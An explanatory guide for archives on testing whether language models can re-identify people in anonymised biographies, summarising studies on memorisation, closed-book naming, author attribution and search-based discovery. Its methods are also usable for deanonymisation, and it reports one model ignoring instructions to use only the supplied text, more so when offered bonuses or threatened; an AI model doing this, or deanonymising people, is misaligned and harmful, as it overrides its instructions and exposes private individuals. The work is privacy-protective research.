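| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 12 of 100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.3% | 9 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 18.7% | 5 of 100 |
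| Mistral-7B | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

A model's size doesn't reliably predict how much it has memorised about an obscure person, so the archive should test several models. Surprised by Mistral-Small-24B's results, Staufer questioned it manually about five lesser-known people, giving it hints from their Wikipedia pages. It gave only general answers, possibly because its developers had filtered or deduplicated the training data.

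Adding other true facts about the person to the sentence lowered the scores in every model. By contrast, the Hubble models recalled a missing fact much better when the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Staufer suggests that the extra facts make several answers plausible. The correction may also lower the scores, because it subtracts whatever the model can guess for "Seni Harcastle". If the prompt already mentions an island childhood and a poetry prize, the model can guess almost as well for her.

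The method can underestimate what a model knows. If Wikidata lists someone as a logician and the model ranks "mathematician" higher, the test records a failure. The method can also overestimate a model's knowledge, because randomly drawn false values may be easy to rule out. Even the lesser-known group consists of people with Wikidata entries, so the results don't extend to people without one.

### Testing models that only chat

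WikiMem needs the probability that a model assigns to a sentence written by the tester. Anyone running an open model can calculate this, but commercial chatbots usually provide probabilities only for the text they generate, if at all. Staufer and Morehouse therefore adapted the method into LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), a browser tool that lets people check their own names. *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same studies and what such tests can establish.

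LMP2 covers 50 of the 243 properties, with up to five phrasings each. It shortens the true value to its first two characters, as in "Ines Harcastle was born in Po", and instructs the model to output only the corrected last word. It then repeats the prompt with 20 random two-letter fragments in place of "Po". A property with five phrasings and one true value therefore takes 105 prompts. The tool ranks the answers by frequency and probability, and reports high confidence if most of the weight falls on one answer.

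To validate the method, Staufer and Morehouse tested eight models on 100 famous people and on 100 invented names made by recombining common first names and surnames. Confidence was higher for the famous people, though the separation was weak for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured accuracy for the famous people with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answers that were true with the share of the true values it found. Grok-3 scored 0.54 and GPT-5 scored 0.47, while the smallest models, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 4B, scored 0.16 and 0.19. The grading was so strict that GPT-5's answer "Japan" for the residence of the artist Hokusai counted as wrong because Wikidata lists "Uraga".

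High confidence did not guarantee a correct answer. Many models kept answering "ambidextrous" when asked which hand a person uses and "+1" when asked for a phone number. When models were asked which websites a person has an account on, their average confidence was about 0.57, but only about 2% of the answers were right. A model that gives the same answer however the question is phrased may be repeating a default answer it gives for everybody.

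### Ordinary people and guesses from a name

Staufer and Morehouse then had 303 residents of 19 EU countries use LMP2 to test GPT-4o on their own names. Each participant chose three properties and judged the answers. The top answer was correct 45% of the time, but accuracy varied widely between properties.

| Property | Top answer correct | Participants who said it was online | Number who chose it |
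|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94.4% | 86.9% | 105 |
| Native language | 76.8% | 66.1% | 56 |
| Place of birth | 38.5% | 33.3% | 39 |
| Residence | 29.2% | 58.3% | 24 |
| Occupation | 6.7% | 83.3% | 30 |
| Date of birth | 4.4% | 48.9% | 44 |
| Father's name | 0% | 12.5% | 8 |

Most of the successes are traits that a name suggests. Participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background reported 50.3% accuracy, compared with 28.4% among those who thought it did not. Someone called Giulia Esposito is probably a woman whose native language is Italian, and a model can infer both from the name without having stored anything about her. Accuracy was similar for rare names (45.6%) and common names (50.0%). If GPT-4o had relied mainly on stored records, accuracy should have been higher for rare names, because fewer people share them.

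Accuracy was 60.8% for details that participants had seen or put online and 32.2% for the rest. Guessing, rather than memory, could produce much of this gap, because gender and native language are both easy to guess and usually online. Occupation is a better test of memory, since it can rarely be guessed from a name. Five in six of the participants who chose occupation said it was online, yet GPT-4o was right for only two of them, so a fact can be on the web without the model being able to produce it.

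Staufer and Morehouse argue that simple guessing does not explain the results, because accuracy stayed fairly high for less common traits such as blue eyes. This evidence is weakened by prompts that contained the first two letters of the right answer, since "bl" suggests blue eyes whoever the person is. The tool also compares each answer with its answer for a generic subject, which should remove part of this effect, but an intruder would not have the hint at all.

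The two correct dates of birth are less likely to be lucky guesses. Staufer and colleagues put the chance of guessing a full date at less than 1 in 35,000, and even with the day supplied it would be roughly 1 in 1,000. But the tool often cut dates short, so some participants may have accepted a partial match.

There is little evidence about the most sensitive facts. In a separate survey of 155 EU residents, people worried most about a model producing their phone number, home address or medical condition. Few people tested such facts when they had the chance. Nine chose a medical condition and four a phone number, and GPT-4o got none of them right. Participants regarded only 4% of the answers as privacy violations, but 72% of participants wanted to be able to have such information corrected or erased.

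The answer alone can't settle where it came from, as Staufer and colleagues stress, but control names at least show how far the name itself explains it. For Ines Harcastle, the archive could ask the same questions about four invented people:

- Ines Fairbourne, who shares her first name
- Maud Harcastle, who shares her surname
- Ines Hardcastle, whose name differs by one letter
- Joan Whitlow, whose name is unrelated but suggests the same region and sex

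If the model answers "English" for the native language of all five, that is no evidence that it knows the poet's. If it gives "Port Ellerby" as the birthplace of the poet alone, it has probably memorised that fact.

### How much current models recognise

Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, used these four kinds of control name in a large test of recent models. They took the 1,000 people whose English Wikipedia pages were viewed most between October 2025 and October 2026, and dropped five entries that were not individuals. They gave three models each name on its own, told them not to guess, and asked whether they recognised a specific person. The models also had to choose one of 16 occupation categories, one of five age brackets and one of six options for country of residence.

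| Model | Public figures recognised | Occupation correct | Age correct | Country correct | Invented names "recognised" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 97.1% | 87.2% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.8% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 87.9% | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.5% | 91.3% | 98.1% | 87.2% | 14.5% |

The figures for occupation, age and country cover only the people the model recognised. It gave the correct gender for more than 99.9% of them. It was least accurate on country, partly because many of these people were born in one country and live in another. The categories are much broader than WikiMem's values, so these percentages can't be compared with Staufer's. For a very famous subject, though, it is safe to assume a current model knows the basic facts, so a test adds little.

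The last column matters more for obscure people. Suppose that an archive asked GPT-5.6 Luna about 1,000 people and that the model had memorised facts about 100 of them. If it claimed to recognise all 100, and also 14.5% of the other 900 (about 130 people), most of its claims would be false.

The models also matched names that were one letter off to the right public figure between 66% and 95% of the time. If a model links "Enaj Doe" to Jane Doe, WikiMem's correction subtracts some of what the model has learned about her, and the score comes out too low. The size of this effect is uncertain because Staufer's garbled names differ from the originals by more than one letter, but unrelated control names avoid it.

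Li and Shi reduced false recognition by requiring models to show that they knew a subject. They asked 36 models one open question about each of 4,685 people, tools, companies and other subjects. Each question gave the subject's name and a short description, such as a job and field. Another model graded the answers and gave credit only for a specific, correct fact that nobody could guess from the question. Invented people scored 0.02 or less, where the score is the share of models that recognised the subject. An archive could use this test without access to probabilities.

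Their results show that recognition falls quickly for people less famous than celebrities. Winners of the Nobel Prize, the Turing Award and the Fields Medal scored above 0.95, working researchers 0.40 and gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad 0.12. People named as authors in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-5 scored 0.09. These scores are averages over strong and weak models. They understate the risk to an individual, because an intruder needs only one model that recognises the subject. Even a score of 0.12 means that about four of the 36 models had specific information about the person.

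Recognition is hard to estimate from a person's record without testing the model. Among 603 researchers, citation measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in scores. Computer science faculty in the United States averaged 0.64, compared with 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India, and faculty at some American universities scored unusually high even among researchers with similar citation counts. Products usually scored higher than the people who made them. For example, the search company Perplexity scored 0.89 and its founder Aravind Srinivas 0.75. Similarly, a model might recognise the poet's book about lighthouses but have no other information about her.

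### Facts that the text leaves out

Facts that a model has memorised about a named person can also distort its account of a text. If an archive asks a chatbot to list the identifying details in a draft that still contains the person's name, the chatbot might include memorised facts that are not in the draft.

Wang and Song tested this with short texts that gave a public figure's name but no occupation, age or country. They told the models to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and otherwise to answer that the property could not be determined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always complied for these three properties. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the remembered occupation 17.0% of the time, the age bracket 14.9% and the country 6.8%, but never did so for the unrelated invented names. For example, it classed Sheryl Crow as an entertainer when the text said only that she liked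 long walks and kept a vegetable garden. The effect for occupation was largest for people who had received steady public attention (30.7 percentage points) and smallest for those known from a single month's news (7.3 points).

Of the 359 answers that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied in this way, 354 were true, so checking them against Wikipedia would make the model look accurate even though the text supported none of them. Promising a bonus for every specific answer raised the rate for occupation to 29.3%, and warning that inaccurate annotators would be dropped from the project raised it to 25.7%. When a text contradicted the facts, for example by describing a film star as a plumber in Winnipeg, all three models followed the text.

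Replacing the name with a placeholder eliminated the unsupported answers, as did adding a sentence reminding the model that the person might only share a name with someone famous. An archive that uses a model to review a draft should therefore remove the name first.

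## Testing whether a model can name the person a text describes

A closed-book test imitates what an intruder with a chatbot might do. The tester gives a model the anonymised text and asks it to name the person described using only its parameters and the text, without web search or other documents. The result is a lower limit on the risk, because a model with search, like most of those Wen and Li tested, can also identify people about whom it has memorised nothing.

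### Running a closed-book test

For the poet's biography, the archive could proceed as follows:

1. Take the exact version it plans to release.
2. Choose several models from different developers, including the strongest available, and switch off web search, file access and memory of earlier chats.
3. Ask for five names in order of likelihood, with a confidence for each, and tell the model to guess even when it is unsure.
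4. Repeat the question many times, in a new session each time.
5. Measure a guessing baseline by asking for five names from a version that keeps only the subject's sex, country and profession.
6. Run the same steps on several invented biographies of similar length and detail.
7. Decide before looking at the answers what will count as a match.

The baseline matters most for famous subjects. A model asked to name a woman poet may list the same five famous names whatever else the text contains, so a correct guess among them is weak evidence that the details in the text gave her away. For Ines Harcastle, the baseline is probably zero.

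Invented biographies show how confident a model sounds when no name is correct. If it offers names for them with 80% confidence, the same confidence in a name for the poet's biography is very little evidence that the name is right.

The match rule should depend on what would lead a reader to the person. The title of the poet's book about lighthouses should count as a match, because anyone can look up who wrote it. A surname alone should count if it is as rare as "Harcastle", but not if it is "Smith".

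New sessions matter because a model may use information about the account holder. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether models can name the author of a text. In an early run, a coding tool quoted the account holder's email address when it attributed a text the account holder had written. The researchers ran nearly all their later tests through the API, the interface developers use to send requests to a model.

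How often a model refuses also depends on the interface. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model released in November 2026, gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when Desai and colleagues used Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used the API. If the model refuses in one product, an archive should try another, since an intruder can do the same.

The test also sends an unreleased text to the company that runs the model. Desai and colleagues used paid services whose terms exclude such text from training, or hosts that retain no data. An archive with a sensitive text could take the same precautions, or run an open model on its own computers.

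### What a run of failures proves

Suppose the archive asks one model 50 times and never gets the poet's name. If the chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 5.8%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the archive can therefore rule out only success rates above about 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit.

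| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Whether 6% is low enough depends on the standard. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for anonymisation tools, counts a person as re-identified when the risk exceeds one in five, which matches common advice to make every record fit at least five people. It also cites guidance from OCHA, the United Nations humanitarian office, setting the acceptable risk at 5% or lower. These thresholds are for the chance that an intruder picks the right person from those who fit the text, so they don't correspond exactly to a success rate per attempt. As a rough guide, 14 clean attempts would meet the 20% threshold, while 50 would just miss the 5% one.

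An intruder can also ask the model repeatedly. If each attempt has a 6% chance of producing the poet's name, 20 attempts have a 71% chance of producing it at least once. The intruder might also have up to 99 other names, but could quickly discard most of them because few poets have run a veterinary practice on an island.

If the archive spreads the 50 attempts over five models, it learns less about each, because ten failures by one model are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. Some settings also make a model return the same answer every time, in which case 50 runs provide no more information than one.

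Desai and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.2 five times on each of 1,240 Reddit comments to see whether repeated attempts identified more of the accounts that wrote them. A single run named the right account for 30–31% of the comments. At least one of the five runs did so for 36.8%, and all five did for 25.0%. Testing each model only once would therefore miss about a sixth of the people whom five attempts would find.

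The same figures show that attempts on most texts either always succeed or always fail, so repeating them on one text reveals almost nothing about other texts. An archive with 1,000 biographies therefore needs to test many of them. If it tests a random 50 thoroughly and no model names anyone, about 58 people in the whole collection could still be identifiable.

### Masked Wikipedia biographies

In *Anonymity at Risk?* (2023, revised 2024), Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus ran a large closed-book test on models of that time. They worked with Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which wanted to know whether language models could identify people in its anonymised rulings. Because nobody outside the court knew the right answers for most rulings, the researchers also built a test from Wikipedia, where the answer is always known.

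The test used 10,000 biographies, drawn at random from those longer than 4,000 characters, with the subject's name masked wherever it appeared. Each model received the first 1,000 characters of a text and gave five guesses at the name. Many of the texts were easy because only the name was masked. The one about Abraham Lincoln still described him as the 16th president of the United States, assassinated in 1865.

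The researchers counted a text as a success if any part of the model's five guesses matched part of the true name. GPT-4 scored 0.71 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.52. The best openly published models, mT0 and Flan-T5, scored 0.37. Blind guessing, using combinations of the five most common English first names and surnames, scored 0.11. Several models, including all sizes of Pythia, scored lower than this.

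A second score counts only matches with the surname, and a weighted score combines the two:

weighted score = 0.35 × partial-name score + 0.65 × surname score

GPT-4's weighted score was 0.65, with a weight of 0.35 on its partial-name score and 0.65 on its surname score. Its partial-name score was 0.71, so its surname score was about 0.62. GPT-4 therefore matched only a first name or some other part of the name for roughly 9% of the biographies, which would rarely identify anyone.

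The weighted score gives surnames more influence but still doesn't require the right person, as four guesses for a biography of George Orwell show.

| Guess | Partial-name score | Surname score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Orwell | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Max Orwell | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| George Harrison | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Eric Blair | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The surname score gives full marks to "Max Orwell", Nyffenegger and colleagues' own example, as a guess for George Orwell, but none to his real name, Eric Blair. It also accepts fragments, such as "Mill" for "Miller". The researchers acknowledge that a partial match may not be enough to find someone who is obscure or has a common name. They recommend checking high-scoring guesses by hand, which is easy for an archive testing a single biography.

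### What made identification easier

Larger models usually scored higher, though the gains shrank as size increased. Flan-T5 rose from 0.28 with 80 million parameters to 0.35 with 3 billion and 0.37 with 11 billion. But the largest BLOOMZ model, with 176 billion parameters, scored 0.28, while a version with 7.1 billion scored 0.34. The smallest Flan-T5 scored surprisingly high for its size. Some of its matches probably came from lucky guesses at first names, or from clues to the name that remained in the text after masking.

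Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, made a larger difference. INCITE, which has 3 billion parameters, scored 0.16 before instruction tuning and 0.37 afterwards. BLOOM scored 0.21 at 7.1 billion parameters, and its instruction-tuned version, BLOOMZ, scored 0.34. Nyffenegger and colleagues conclude that both versions contained the same information, but that the tuned one interpreted the question correctly. A model that fails to name someone may therefore still contain the information needed to do so, and a better prompt could be enough to get the name.

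Scores also rose steeply as texts lengthened to about 2,000 characters, roughly 500 tokens, and then levelled off in most models. By this measure, cutting a biography from ten pages to five would do little to hide its subject's identity, but reducing it to a short paragraph might help.

Paraphrasing did little to hide who a text described. The researchers had a program reword every sentence, then gave five of the better open models 1,000 characters of either version. The average score fell from 0.35 with the original wording to 0.33 with the paraphrase. With eight sentences of each, it fell from 0.33 to 0.28, but part of this drop probably comes from lost facts. The reworded sentences averaged 95 characters instead of 141, and one about a baseball player had lost his dates of birth and death. The small effect of paraphrasing is what one would expect if the models recognise people by memorised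 facts rather than remembered sentences.

Neither page views nor the number of edits to the page correlated with success in this test. This seems to contradict Staufer's finding that models have memorised much more about people with a high web presence. The likely reason is that Nyffenegger and colleagues had already excluded every short biography. Extra popularity may make little difference among people with long Wikipedia articles, but the test did not include people with short articles or none.

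### Swiss court rulings

The models did far worse on real rulings. Nyffenegger and colleagues gave them up to 10,000 characters of each of 7,673 rulings from 2019. Most of the models in this test were small and had Swiss news or legal texts in their training data. The models mostly returned words from the ruling, blanks, or single letters like those the court uses in place of names. Two models, each with 561 million parameters, correctly named one person, the same in both cases. The court checked the plausible guesses because only it knew who the people were.

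One success in 7,673 rulings is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because it mainly reflects the performance of models that were too small and had no instruction tuning. GPT-4 was by far the best model on Wikipedia, but Nyffenegger and colleagues tried it on only 50 rulings, chosen because other models had made the most reasonable guesses about them. Despite instructions to guess, GPT-4 kept answering that it didn't know or that the person was not in the text. The researchers suggest that OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy or to avoid making things up.

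These 50 refusals shouldn't be counted as failures. If GPT-4 never tried to name anyone, they don't support even the weak conclusion that its success rate is below 6%. Refusals also protect people only as long as the developer keeps that behaviour and nobody finds a way around it. The court result therefore doesn't show what GPT-4 could have done, let alone what current models can do.

The researchers then tested seven rulings in which they had already identified the person by hand from newspaper reports. No model named anyone from the rulings alone. The researchers then built a collection of the relevant articles, about 100 per case, mixed with 1,000 unrelated ones. GPT-3.5 summarised each ruling, a search program found the five most similar passages from the articles, and GPT-4 read these with the summary. GPT-4 identified five of the seven people, one by full name. GPT-3.5 identified four.

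Seven cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, as five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 96%. The researchers had also chosen the cases because they could be solved, and had found some of the articles by searching for the person's name, which a real intruder wouldn't know. Still, the experiment shows that a ruling can pass a closed-book test but fail once the model has the right newspaper articles. No single article was enough, so the model had to combine details from several, as the researchers had done. It missed the two people the researchers had found easiest to identify.

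### Celebrities described by strangers

Human readers are a useful comparison. In *Textwash*, Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes (2022) tested a free offline anonymisation program of the same name, which replaces names, places, dates, occupations and other identifying details with labelled placeholders. They paid 401 people to each write short descriptions of a British celebrity, a little-known person with a Wikipedia page, and an invented person. After Textwash had processed the descriptions, 366 other people tried to name the subjects.

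| Subject | Descriptions identified |
|---|---|
| Very famous | 18.25% |
| Little-known, with a Wikipedia page | 2.01% |
| Invented | 1.01% |

Nobody can recognise an invented person, so the 1.01% must come from names that Textwash failed to remove or from a loose match rule. The last two rows represent roughly eight texts and four texts, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the invented subjects for comparison, the 2.01% would have looked like evidence that readers sometimes recognised little-known people.

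The match rule was loose. To allow for typing errors, Kleinberg and colleagues compared how often each letter appeared in the guess and in the true name, regardless of order, and required a similarity of 0.75. "Daniel Craig" and "Daniel Radcliffe" have a similarity of 0.84 by this measure, so an intruder who confused the two actors would have been counted as correct.

A second study used 1,080 descriptions of 20 celebrities, and the intruders identified the celebrity in 26.39% of the descriptions. The remaining clues were often details that no list of identifiers would include. One intruder recognised Kate Middleton from an illness in pregnancy and a famous sister, although Textwash had removed the name of the illness. Another recognised Daniel Craig because the text said he would not play the role again.

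Patsakis and Lykousas (2023), in *Man vs the machine*, gave the same 1,080 anonymised descriptions to GPT-3.5. It named the right celebrity in 784 of them (72.6%), nearly three times the human rate. When they asked for a second guess about the texts it had got wrong, it named another 77 correctly, which raised the total to 79.7%. The model also kept confusing J. K. Rowling with the singer Sam Smith, which led them to find that eight descriptions were labelled with the wrong one of these two names.

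The model was probably much better than the human readers, but the comparison exaggerates the gap. Kleinberg and colleagues told the model that the subject was a celebrity and required it to give the most likely name, whereas the human readers could answer that they didn't know. The researchers also averaged the similarity scores of the two or so people who read each description. If one named the celebrity correctly and the other gave no name, the average was about 0.5 and the description counted as unidentified. An archive cares whether anyone can identify the subject, and by that standard the human readers had a success rate above 26.39%.

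The 1,080 texts describe only 20 people, so they are not 1,080 independent tests. The result shows that an ordinary 2023 chatbot could recognise very famous people from descriptions that a good masking tool had processed. Patsakis and Lykousas did not test the little-known subjects, whose situation is closer to that of the poet. GPT-3.5 anonymised the descriptions only slightly better than Textwash did, and careful editing takes more than a single request to a chatbot.

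### Current models and the authors of texts

Models have improved greatly since then. The clearest recent evidence about naming people from memory comes from a slightly different task, in which Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no search, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing.

Their largest dataset consisted of 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had ever been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. One of the researchers had been a programme chair of the conference and ran this part alone, with approval from an ethics board. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, compared with 48.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, 37.7% for Gemini 4 Argon, 22.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 5.4% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash,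 an open model. These scores allowed initials and missing middle names. When the researchers required the exact name, Claude Fable 5.2's score fell to 50.2%.

They also collected Reddit comments posted after Claude Fable 5.2's training data ended and asked the model for each commenter's username. Success depended heavily on how active the account had been in the same forum over a year.

| Posts and comments in that forum | Comments tested | Named by Claude Fable 5.2 | Named by Claude Opus 5.5 |
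|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

The researchers removed names and other direct clues before the tests but left in references to the writer's own work. Such references made a large difference in a separate set of published reviews, where Claude Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited themselves and 17% of the rest.

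These percentages are for identifying the person who wrote a text, not the person it describes. The models recognised writers by the style and usual topics they had learned from those writers' other texts. How much a person has written can differ greatly from how much has been written about them. For example, a footballer may be the subject of thousands of articles without having written any. Given an archivist's biography of the poet, a model might identify the archivist but not the poet.

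Paraphrasing a text should do more to hide its writer than the person it describes. When Desai et al. had a model disguise the style of 398 reviews donated by colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying the writers fell from 41% to 16%. Rewording the Wikipedia biographies had made little difference to whether their subjects could be identified. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different models and rewriting tools.

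Many biographical texts, such as interview transcripts, memoirs and biographies that quote letters at length, expose their subjects through both personal facts and the subjects' own phrasing. For these texts, the archive should ask each model who is speaking or writing as well as whom the text describes.

### Predicting who is at risk

A model's familiarity with a writer was the best predictor Desai and colleagues found of whether it could name that writer from a text. To measure familiarity, they gave the model only a name or username and asked it to rate how well it knew the person from 0 to 3. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 76% of the reviews by ICML reviewers it rated 3, and of none of the reviews by those it rated 0. For Reddit accounts, Claude Opus 5.5's familiarity ratings predicted its success better than the number of posts did.

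Li and Shi's objection to asking a model to rate how familiar a person is still applies, because the ratings may reflect general fame more than that model's own knowledge. Desai and colleagues' results fit this, since one model's ratings also predicted another model's success at naming writers. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer for 56% of the stories by people whom Gemini 4 Argon rated as known, and for fewer than 1% of the others. Ratings are therefore a reasonable way to choose which texts in a large collection to test first.

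A low familiarity rating doesn't show that a text is safe. Gemini 4 Argon correctly named the accounts behind 126 Reddit comments, and 70 of these comments came from accounts it had not rated as familiar. More computation helps most with people who are barely familiar to a model. Claude Fable 5.2's success rate on accounts it rated as a little familiar rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest. This group had only 19 accounts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but an archive should still run its tests at the highest setting.

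Intruders can often tell from a model's stated confidence which answers to believe. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more on the public texts, it was right 87% of the time, whereas DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right only 7% of the time in the same confidence range. The archive therefore has to interpret each model's stated confidence separately.

Intruders may also know who the candidates are. Desai and colleagues repeated the test on 2,000 of the ICML reviews and added the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt. Claude Fable 5.2's success rate rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers were missing from the list. The poet's biography says she served on the town council, and a list of former councillors is probably easy to find. After the closed-book test, the archive could add such a list to the prompt and repeat the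 question.

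## Finding out whether memory, inference or web search made the identification

If a model names the poet of Port Ellerby, the archive needs to know how the model identified her, because the remedy depends on it. If the model has memorised facts about her, the archive can make those facts less precise in the text. If the model found her on a web page, removing facts from the model won't help, and the archive has to edit the details that match the page. If the model inferred a trait from a turn of phrase, the archive has to remove the phrase, even though it looks harmless.

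Inference alone can't produce a name. A model may infer that the subject is probably Scottish and in her sixties, but the name has to come from the model's parameters, a search result or a supplied document. Researchers have therefore varied these sources by comparing people about whom the model has probably memorised a lot with people about whom it has memorised less, switching search on and off, or controlling which documents the model can read.

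How a model identifies someone also affects how far the result applies to other people. A model that names a footballer from memory may have memorised nothing about a provincial vet, whereas a web search could identify anyone with a page that matches the text.

### British and West African celebrities

In *Striking the Balance*, Kokmel, Abbas and Tchappi (2025) extended the British celebrity test to people who probably appear less often in training text. They collected 752 descriptions of 20 celebrities from Nigeria and Ivory Coast, written by 104 people, and compared them with the 1,080 existing descriptions of 20 British celebrities. They anonymised both sets with the same tools, then asked GPT-3.5 who each text described. The tools included Textwash and spaCy, a free program that finds names, places and dates. For the last row of the table, GPT-3.5 also rewrote Textwash's output with the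 placeholders deleted.

| Anonymised with | British celebrities named | West African celebrities named |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 73.9% | 23.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.0% | 37.9% |
| Textwash | 61.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3 | 49.7% | 12.9% |
| Textwash, then GPT-3.5 | 49.4% | 1.5% |

The best evidence that memory caused the gap comes from badly anonymised texts. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 left many dates, places and jobs in the West African descriptions, yet GPT-3.5 often still couldn't name the person. It identified people from British texts that contained some of the same kinds of detail.

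The wrong guesses also suggest gaps in what the model had memorised. Only 25% of the names GPT-3.5 gave for the West African texts processed by spaCy were African. Kokmel and colleagues give the example of the Nigerian footballer Victor Osimhen, for whom the model might answer "David Beckham" or "Cristiano Ronaldo". The model would have inferred that the text was about a famous footballer, but named one about whom it had memorised more.

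The British rate is 3 times the West African one after spaCy and 34 times after Textwash and GPT-3.5 together. The ratio is probably smaller after spaCy because spaCy left some celebrities' names in the text, which a model can copy without using memory. The last row is therefore the better guide to what memory contributes, although its 1.5% represents only 11 texts.

Other differences between the two sets could explain part of the gap. Different volunteers wrote them, and one group may have included more detail. The tools may also miss different details in West African texts. A model that tends to guess Western names will sometimes identify a British celebrity by luck, and the study has no guessing baseline to correct for this. Each set covers only 20 people, so a few very recognisable ones could change the rate.

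These problems probably can't account for a gap of 58 percentage points after Textwash. Patsakis and Lykousas got 72.6% from GPT-3.5 on the same British texts, compared with 61.9% here, so a different prompt or model version may change the result by about 11 points.

Asking GPT-3.5 about the 40 celebrities by name would have been a useful extra check. If it could give Osimhen's birthplace and club, its failure to name him would be due to the reversal curse or a tendency to guess Western names, not to a lack of memorised facts.

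The percentages are out of date because GPT-3.5 is from 2022 and newer models have memorised far more from little-viewed Wikipedia pages. A current model would probably name many of the West African celebrities, but unequal coverage still matters for less famous people, such as the academics in Li and Shi's tests.

### The same interviews with and without search

Wen and Li compared memory and search on the same people, which avoids most of these problems. They based their 822 synthetic interviews on people from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users answer questions about their lives and work. Each person had linked to at least one web page that was still available. A model extracted facts from these pages, and GPT-5.4-mini wrote an interview in which the person answered eight questions about using AI at work. Two other models flagged contradictions and any exposed identifiers, and human reviewers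 checked the flagged interviews. When 30 people tried to tell these interviews from real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance.

The five best of 15 model set-ups all used search, and each named between 47.0% and 48.3% of the interviewees. Of the four models also run without search, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash each named 15–28% from memory, while the older and smaller GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%.

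These totals don't show how a model with search identified any particular person. To find out, Wen and Li recorded when the person's name first appeared in a search result and when the model first used it in a query. Suppose a model reads the poet's biography and immediately searches for "Ines Harcastle Port Ellerby". No search result has given it the name, so the name must have come from the model's memory, and the search serves to confirm it. Wen and Li call this corroboration. If the model instead searches for "vet wins national poetry prize 2004", reads a page that names her and only then searches for her name, they call it discovery.

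They then tested these labels by running two of the models again on the same interviews with search switched off.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Corroboration, share of all interviews | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| Of these, still named without search | 81% | 80% |
| Discovery, share of all interviews | 19.1% | 20.8% |
| Of these, still named without search | 25% | 18% |

The large difference between the reruns suggests that the order of events is a good but imperfect guide to the route. A model may have memorised someone but search for the details first, which would explain why some "discovered" people remain identifiable without search. A model can also produce a name from memory in one run and not in the next, so a failed rerun doesn't prove that it hadn't memorised the person.

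For Kimi K3, the share of these identifications that would survive without search is

(0.81 × 22.4 + 0.25 × 19.1) / (22.4 + 19.1) = 55%

The same calculation gives 49% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Taking down every web page about these people would therefore have prevented only about half of the identifications. The calculation leaves out people whose names the model never used in a query, because they can't be classified by the order of events.

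Discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration for the two Gemini set-ups and for GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting. These models may have memorised less about the interviewees, or they may search before producing a name. Wen and Li ran them only with search, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

When the right name appeared in a search result, the models identified the person 91.2% of the time. But even the best set-up found a page with the name for only 53.3% of the interviews. An editor who wants to prevent discovery should therefore concentrate on details that would make useful search terms.

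An archive can use the same method if its chatbot displays its search queries. If the poet's name appears in the first query, the archive should run the closed-book test again with more attempts. If the name appears only after a search result, the archive can probably tell from the queries which details led to her.

### Who the interviewees are

Everyone in the sample had a web presence, which makes them easier to identify than most people. Wen and Li removed r/IAmA pages from the search results but couldn't remove them from the models' training data. Some identifications from memory may therefore rely on the posts in which people introduced themselves.

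The interviews may also reveal more than real ones do. Wen and Li prioritised realism over completeness, but they also told GPT-5.4-mini to include as many of the person's attributes as it naturally could. On average, an interview stated or implied about half of them.

Five occupations account for 57% of the sample: journalists, filmmakers, company heads and founders, professors, and actors. Professors were the easiest to identify. On average, a set-up named 51% of them with high confidence, compared with 6% of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer, research topic and publications are all indexed online and together fit one person, whereas a whole cast shares a film credit. But the ranking also partly reflects the topic of the interviews, which included a smaller share of the actors' attributes, perhaps because acting credits rarely come up in a conversation about AI at work.

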